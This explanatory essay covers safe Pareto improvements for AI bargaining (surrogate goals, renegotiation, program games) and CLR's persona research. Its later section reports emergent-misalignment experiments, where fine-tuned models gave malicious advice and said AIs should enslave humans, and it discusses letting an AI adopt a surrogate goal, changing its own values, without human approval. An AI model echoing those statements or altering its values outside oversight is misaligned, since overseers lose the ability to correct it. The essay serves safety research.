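A surrogate goal might be useful even to an agent that refuses every threat. If all threateners predicted the refusal and left the agent alone, it would not need the surrogate. But some might have committed themselves to punishing anyone who refuses. If they recognised the surrogate and found it slightly easier to target, they could punish the agent by wasting resources instead of creating suffering.

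Whether the surrogate goal works would also depend on the threatener's motives and the agents around her. If Alice lives among agents that would punish her for creating suffering, she has a further reason to prefer waste. If she is spiteful and only wants to frustrate Bob's preferences, the surrogate might satisfy her as long as Bob really hates it, but it would not if she enjoys suffering for its own sake.

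If distant threateners never notice the surrogate, Bob faces the same threats as before, so trying the idea would usually do little harm. The main exception is a surrogate that is too easy to threaten, which could attract agents that would otherwise have left him alone. He might then turn more of his matter into crystal to stop them from wasting theirs.

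## Whether agents would accept such designs, and what developers could do now

A surrogate goal protects Bob only if Alice chooses to threaten that goal instead of what he really cares about. Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. An agent may still refuse an SPI, and developers may build AIs that cannot implement one.

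### What makes an improvement safe

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider people who send delegates to bargain for them and can't put probabilities on what the delegates will do, but can change their instructions. Suppose Alice and Bob each send a delegate, who can either demand a disputed territory or yield. If both delegates demand it, war breaks out. The table gives Alice's payoff first, then Bob's.

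| | Bob's delegate demands | Bob's delegate yields |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's delegate demands | −10, −10 | 2, 0 |
| Alice's delegate yields | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Alice and Bob could tell their delegates to hold a harmless contest instead of a war, and to dislike the contest as much as Alice and Bob dislike war. The delegates would then face the same payoffs as before. If they make the same choices, the outcome changes only when both demand the territory, in which case Alice and Bob lose nothing instead of 10 each. Alice and Bob can therefore agree to this without knowing how likely a war was.

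More formally, let Γ be the original game, Γˢ the game under the new instructions, and Π the delegates' way of playing any game. The new instructions are an SPI if every party does at least as well under Π(Γˢ) as under Π(Γ), for every Π that meets certain assumptions. According to *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025), proofs typically assume that delegates ignore any option that is always worse than another, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way.

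DiGiovanni gives a more general definition in the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda of April 2026. Let p be a list of strategies, one for each agent, and let Uᵢ(p) be agent i's payoff when they all follow those strategies. A change f is an SPI for a set P of such lists if

Uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ Uᵢ(p)

for every agent i and every p in P. The agents don't know in advance which of these strategies they will end up using.

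The victims of an executed threat are not parties to the bargain, so this definition protects them only if one of the parties cares about them. When Alice threatens to cause suffering, Bob usually does care, because his hatred of suffering is why she chose that threat.

### Renegotiation and simulated conflict

A surrogate goal changes what an agent cares about. Renegotiation changes only what happens when bargaining fails. DiGiovanni illustrates it with the earlier case of two agents negotiating over a successor's values, in which Bob demands 50% and Alice demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device. Each could put their strategy into a program that works like this:

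1. If the other side doesn't use a program of this kind, follow the original strategy.
2. If it does, still make the original demand.
3. If the demands clash, propose that both sides try to seize control without using a doomsday device.
4. If the other side proposes the same thing, do it. Otherwise, follow the original strategy.

Bob still demands 50% and Alice still demands 80%, so they still fight, but nobody sets off the device. The fallback is a fight rather than a compromise because the result of a fight doesn't depend on what either side demanded. If they instead agreed to split the difference between their demands, Alice would get 65%, and she could raise that to 75% by demanding everything.

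They could also avoid a real war through simulated conflict, in which both sides bargain as they originally would have but, if they fail to agree, simulate a war and honour the result. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes a lottery that works in a similar way. Suppose a territory is worth 100, Alice would win a war for it 60% of the time, and each side would lose 30 by fighting. War is then worth 30 to Alice and 10 to Bob on average. A lottery that gives Alice a 60% chance of getting the territory, and Bob a 40% chance, is worth 60 to her and 40 to him. A detailed simulation of a war might contain beings that suffer, so the lottery seems safer if both sides can agree on the odds.

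DiGiovanni considers SPIs unusually robust for two reasons. The agents don't have to agree on what division is fair, which even advanced AIs might fail to do. And in renegotiation, simulated conflict and surrogate goals, each side adopts the SPI without changing its demands. Raising them would make conflict more likely, and lowering them would make the agent easier to exploit.

### Why an agent might refuse

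If everyone adopts the same SPI, everyone does at least as well as under their original strategies. But Bob may worry that Alice will choose a more aggressive strategy once she knows that a clash will do less damage, much as people with insurance may take more risks.

The earlier example of uncertain demands shows how this could happen. Half of all Bobs would give up to 10 to avoid Alice's threat, and the other half at most 2. If executing the threat would cost Alice 8, she does best to demand 2, which every Bob pays. An SPI that reduces her loss to 1 makes demanding 10 worthwhile, even though half of the Bobs will refuse. The SPI leaves the Bobs who concede worse off, because they now lose 10 instead of 2. Bob can protect himself by accepting the SPI only if Alice demands no more than she would have without it.

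That condition doesn't help if Alice opts out. She might take Bob's willingness to participate as a sign that he fears conflict, and so demand more. In a later 2026 post, the Center on Long-Term Risk lists "signalling aggressiveness" among the reasons an agent might expect to do better by opting out.

Even if both want an SPI, they may insist on different ones. Alice may accept only a lottery that reflects her 60% chance of winning a war, while Bob accepts only an even one. If neither gives way, they fight the real war. Researchers call this the SPI selection problem, and it is a smaller version of the problem SPIs were meant to solve.

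### A guarantee for agents that can read each other's programs

DiGiovanni and colleagues found conditions under which agents would overcome all three obstacles. In their model, called a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other's program and then chooses an action. Each player picks the program that seems best given their beliefs about what the other will submit, and those beliefs may be wrong.

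In their main example, Alice and Bob are scheduling a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to Alice and 1 to Bob, slot 2 is worth 1 to Alice and 3 to Bob, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If they choose different slots, they don't meet and both get 0. Each might think the other's program will probably give in to a firm demand. If so, Alice submits "always slot 1", Bob submits "always slot 2", and both get 0, even though their programs could have responded to each other.

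DiGiovanni and colleagues first show that each player would be willing to add *some* form of renegotiation to whatever program they had in mind. The program acts as it would have anyway unless the other side will renegotiate to the same outcome, in which case both players do at least as well as before. The players still need a way to choose the same fallback.

To solve part of that problem, each program specifies a set of acceptable fallbacks, and a shared rule picks one from the overlap. Alice and Bob can each safely include fallbacks that are worth exactly 1 to the other and at least 1 to themselves. Their sets overlap at slot 3, so they meet then instead of not at all.

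Alice chooses 1 for Bob because he would get the same by giving in and accepting slot 1. If she offered him a better fallback, he would have a reason to hold out for it. Her offer must also depend on his program. If she always included slot 3, the rule might choose it when Bob's program would have accepted something worse for him and better for her.

An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. The general result is that, under the paper's assumptions, players have no reason to reject programs that guarantee each of them at least their payoff from the efficient outcome they like least. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that, in games where the players' interests partly conflict, some beliefs would lead players to get no more than this minimum.

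Suppose Alice threatens Bob. He would lose 10 by conceding, which is the most he could give, and 100 if she executed the threat. Alice would gain 10 if he conceded and lose 1 if she executed the threat. Execution is worse for both than concession or no threat, so it isn't efficient. The guarantee is that Bob loses no more than 10 and Alice loses nothing. This is valuable if executed threats are the main danger. But if Bob could hand over everything he owns, the guarantee would only be that he ends up no worse off than if he did so.

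The proof requires players to be certain that others won't punish them for being willing to renegotiate. It also assumes that a player who expects to do equally well with or without the extra fallbacks will include them. DiGiovanni has since given two reasons to doubt that nobody will punish. First, agents may set their demands using crude information, such as whether the other side uses SPIs at all, because responding to finer details could let others exploit them. An agent that opts out might then demand more from every participant.

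Lukas Finnveden raised the other doubt, which is about the published algorithm. Bob can get 1 by accepting slot 1, but he can also hold out for slot 2, knowing that Alice's program will still offer him slot 3. He has little to lose by holding out, so Alice can't be confident that he won't. DiGiovanni thinks she could avoid this by offering the fallback only if Bob doesn't become more demanding in response, but has not confirmed that this works formally. The result is therefore better evidence that agents could have a reason to accept an SPI than that they would.

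### Keeping demands independent of the remedy

Alice may want proof that Bob isn't using an SPI as an excuse to bargain harder. DiGiovanni distinguishes two conditions Alice might set. Participation independence means that Bob makes the same demand he would have made if Alice had not participated. Foreknowledge independence means that he makes the same demand he would have made if he had known, before deciding on it, that she would not participate.

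| Situation | Bob's demand |
|---|---|
| Bob expects Alice to participate, and she does | 60% |
| Bob expects Alice to participate, but she doesn't | 60% |
| Bob knows from the start that Alice won't participate | 50% |

This Bob satisfies participation independence, because Alice's actual choice makes no difference to his demand. But he asked for an extra 10% because he expected the SPI to limit the damage, which violates foreknowledge independence. If Alice then opts out, his higher demand may cause a real conflict.

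The argument for participation independence is that if Bob satisfies it, Alice doesn't weaken her bargaining position by joining. Researchers disagree about whether foreknowledge independence is also necessary. It would at least ensure that giving an AI an SPI didn't make it more dangerous to agents that reject SPIs. But it is harder to achieve, because Bob may have been making decisions for years expecting to use an SPI.

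Another difficulty is what Oesterheld calls the "justification gap". A proof may show that a new strategy is better for everyone than the default one, but the agents could also choose a third strategy. For example, Bob is tempted to refuse every surrogate threat, as described earlier. A proof that a surrogate goal is better than his original strategy gives him no reason to resist that temptation.

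DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close the gap by not treating any strategy as the default. Bob can compare any program he is considering, including one that always refuses, with a version that also renegotiates. This seems a real advance, but it depends on the same beliefs about punishment.

### When nobody can verify a commitment

The guarantee relies heavily on agents being able to read each other's programs. The table shows how well its main assumptions would hold if the agents had no contact. Its entries are inferences from the model, which DiGiovanni and colleagues did not design for acausal threats.

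| Assumption | Without contact |
|---|---|
| Each agent can read the other's program exactly | Fails, although a very accurate model might do instead |
| Each agent knows the possible outcomes and what they are worth to both | Probably fails, because each must guess what the other values |
| Neither agent sees the other's choice before making its own | Holds |
| An agent's choice of program doesn't change its beliefs about which program the other chose | Doubtful for agents that see their decisions as linked |
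| Nobody punishes willingness to renegotiate | Unknown, and nobody could observe a violation |
| Both agents use the same rule to choose among acceptable fallbacks | They would have to guess the same rule |

The model assumes that Alice holds her beliefs about which program Bob submitted fixed while she compares her own options, even though his program can respond to hers. An evidential agent might not do this, because choosing an aggressive program could be evidence that similar agents have chosen one too. That could make renegotiation more or less attractive, depending on whom the agent thinks it resembles. Causal agents fit the assumption better, but they have no reason to make acausal threats.

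Agents also need to verify what each other would have done. Bob wants to know that Alice would have demanded just as much if he had not participated, and he couldn't learn this even from a complete record of her actions. DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals might reduce the problem for agents in contact. If Alice can verify that Bob's AI has the surrogate goal, and that Bob has delegated all the bargaining to it, she may not need to check how it would have behaved in other circumstances.

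Sauerberg and Oesterheld study promises that other players can check afterwards by watching the game. In disarmament, for example, a player promises never to use certain actions, and anyone who sees such an action knows the promise was broken. This requires much less than reading source code, but Bob can't check Alice's promise this way if he will never see what she does.

If distant agents could predict each other very accurately, they might do without a surrogate. Alice would work out whether Bob would have conceded to a threat of suffering. If so, he would make her crystal. If not, she would do nothing, which both would prefer to her creating the suffering. But Bob would have to make the crystal even though he knew that refusing would no longer lead to any suffering, so he would be tempted to stop conceding. Alice would have a reason to accept the arrangement only if she could accurately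 predict that he would resist this temptation.

If Alice wrongly thinks that Bob doesn't use such a program, she follows her original strategy and may carry out the threat, as she would have without an SPI. If she wrongly thinks that he does use one, she might not carry out the threat when he refuses, which would spare the people she would have harmed. Poor prediction therefore seems more likely to make renegotiation useless than harmful, as long as expecting renegotiation to work doesn't lead either side to demand more.

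### How early choices could remove the option

In *CLR's 2027 SPI agenda plans*, DiGiovanni (2026) expects advanced AIs to be better able than humans to implement SPIs, partly because they will be better at making commitments. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) therefore focuses on keeping that option open for them. Early decisions could leave an AI unable to use an SPI, or make the agents it bargains with unwilling to accept one.

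The April agenda gives an example of how a sensible safety rule could do this. To prevent misalignment, developers forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. Later, a war between AIs kills all humans. The surviving AI can't ask for approval, so it can never adopt a surrogate goal, even if one would prevent something much worse. DiGiovanni suggests letting an AI adopt a surrogate goal without approval when it is impossible to consult humans.

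DiGiovanni thinks this exception would add very little risk of misalignment. But the AI would have to judge correctly what counts as a surrogate goal and whether humans are out of reach. Developers who don't trust its judgement might prefer to approve a particular surrogate goal in advance. A rule with no exception could also matter for acausal threats, because a distant threatener that predicted the rule would know there was no surrogate to target.

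Other agents may lose their reason to cooperate if an AI makes its commitments in the wrong order, for instance by fixing its demands before it adopts a surrogate goal. If an AI commits to an SPI too late, others may also have already made incompatible commitments.

The choice of decision theory could have a similar effect. Some people argue that an updateless agent doesn't need commitments in the usual sense, but DiGiovanni counts resolving to follow updateless decision theory as itself a commitment. AIs may not correct their attitudes to decision theory as they become more capable, so an early AI's attitudes could affect whether its successors want SPIs. This seems especially important for acausal threats, which depend heavily on how agents connect their own choices with those of others.

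### Whether AIs would find these solutions themselves

DiGiovanni thinks AIs will probably use SPIs by default, but doesn't think this is overwhelmingly likely. An AI able to threaten a whole civilisation might still not discover SPIs without help, because progress in other abilities may not make it good at reasoning about unfamiliar ways to bargain. It could also make a crude commitment before thinking carefully. Even if AIs can still use SPIs later, they may not do so before a conflict breaks out. DiGiovanni argues that when the possible harm is so large, a modest increase in the chance of using SPIs is worth having.

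This answer is convincing only if AIs gain the power to bind themselves before they can judge which commitments are wise. Kokotajlo's argument about commitment races gives some reason to expect that, but it also suggests a limit to what advice can achieve, since an AI that knows about SPIs may still think waiting is too risky. DiGiovanni wants to compile a checklist of early choices that could rule out SPIs, but accepts that the checklist would help little if most of the danger came from broad pressure to commit first.

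The proposed steps for developers are to include good explanations of SPIs in training data, avoid absolute rules that would prevent useful commitments, and consult a checklist of risk factors before making important decisions. CLR plans to write a case for these measures aimed at technical staff, using precedents such as single combat between champions and "counting coup", in which Plains warriors won honour by touching an enemy instead of killing him. It doesn't currently ask companies for expensive or far-reaching changes to training, which seems right while researchers still disagree about when agents would accept an SPI.

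### Testing current models

CLR discussed proposals for AI companies at a workshop in February 2026. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), outside participants stressed the need for clearer concepts and for tests of behaviour that is unambiguously bad. The April agenda therefore proposes to look for cases in which a model:

- recommends or makes a commitment that could rule out an SPI, including when a user asks for it;
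- fails to suggest an SPI when one is clearly advisable;
- misunderstands what an SPI is, even after reading an explanation;
- rejects an SPI because of a mistake about the other side's incentives;
- treats a disputed question about SPIs as settled;
- makes a high-stakes decision without looking into SPIs, despite having the time and tools to do so.

The tests would begin with conversations, then move on to language models that negotiate through other AI agents, and then to richer simulations such as *Welfare Diplomacy*, a variant of the board game Diplomacy. The researchers would also check whether simply giving a model material about SPIs improves its behaviour. DiGiovanni focuses on clear mistakes because training a model to change its general approach to bargaining could have large, harmful side effects. For example, a model that learned to distrust all commitments might refuse those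 that make cooperation possible.

By summer, CLR had posted a brief report on initial tests of whether models would make unwise commitments. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) follows up the general strategy with a guide to the workflow, the next steps and what should count as a clear failure. This work is at an early stage, and DiGiovanni warns that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts. It is also unclear how well evidence from current models will apply to future ones.

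In April, DiGiovanni found anecdotally that models were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with plenty of context, though they could help with some tasks. Models get excellent scores on decision-theory questions with known answers, but much SPI research involves questions without them, where a model has to notice that two similar conditions are different or that a plausible objection misses the point. Newer models may already be better at this.

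CLR is building a benchmark to find out which of these tasks it can safely delegate to AIs. Its tasks include proving results, finding errors in theoretical claims and reproducing unpublished findings. For now, CLR intends to keep the benchmark private instead of giving it to companies as a training target, because better conceptual reasoning could also have harmful uses.

Few people work on this. The Center on Long-Term Risk estimated the total effort on SPIs at about 2.5 full-time staff when it announced a four-week training course held in August 2026. In its summer update, it also named limited capacity as the main obstacle to progress. The plans for 2027 may still change as experts comment on them.

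### Preventing spite, sadism and excessive punishment

The other main research programme at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) doesn't rely on agents accepting a new way to bargain, so its results could also matter for agents that have no contact with each other. CLR's *Model Persona Research Agenda* covers how language models acquire traits such as spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness, and how to influence that process. It replaces an earlier programme of measuring traits that might lead to harmful conflict, and also covers AIs that might create suffering for reasons unrelated to conflict.

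In this research, a persona is a collection of traits that tend to occur together. If a model has learned from its training text that certain traits belong together, teaching it one of them may bring out the others. This could explain why training on a narrow task sometimes changes a model's behaviour much more broadly.

Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code. Some then gave malicious advice or said that AIs should enslave humans, and up to 50% of answers were misaligned. Anders Cairns Woodruff found a weaker effect after training GPT-4.1 only on expressions of unpopular taste, for example in music and architecture. It gave misaligned answers to the earlier experiment's questions 15.9% of the time. Removing openly cruel examples from training data may therefore not be enough to prevent malicious traits.

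Daniel Tan and colleagues developed a partial remedy called inoculation prompting. They add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait during training, then remove it for testing. In a simple demonstration, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters, and the instruction told the model to speak Spanish. Without the instruction, the model still wrote in capitals but answered in English. Because the instruction had made the Spanish unsurprising, training put less pressure on the model to adopt it as a general habit.

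A developer might use the same method to stop a model from becoming vengeful when its training data contains revenge. But later research found that prompts resembling the training instruction can still bring out the unwanted trait. Kajetan Dymkiewicz and colleagues reduced this problem by also training the model on examples they were confident were safe, using varied prompts that didn't ask for the trait. No one has yet shown that either method would keep a powerful AI from carrying out threats, which would arise in situations very different from these experiments.

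The Center on Long-Term Risk decided in 2026 to focus this programme on malevolent personas. Its *A Case for Model Persona Research* argues that preventing such personas probably reduces the risk of extinction as well as the risk of astronomical suffering. Developers can therefore have good reasons to do this work even if they doubt that distant agents will ever threaten each other.
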